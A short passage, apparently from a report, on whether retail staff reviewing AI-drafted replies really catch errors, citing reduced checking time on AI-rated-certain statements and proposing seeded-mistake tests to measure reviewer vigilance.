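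Shorter review times also don't show whether reviewers catch the errors that reach them. In Agarwal and colleagues' first round, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. Staff who see many good drafts in a row might likewise start approving them with little checking. The retailer can test this by adding drafts with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many its staff correct before a reply goes out.
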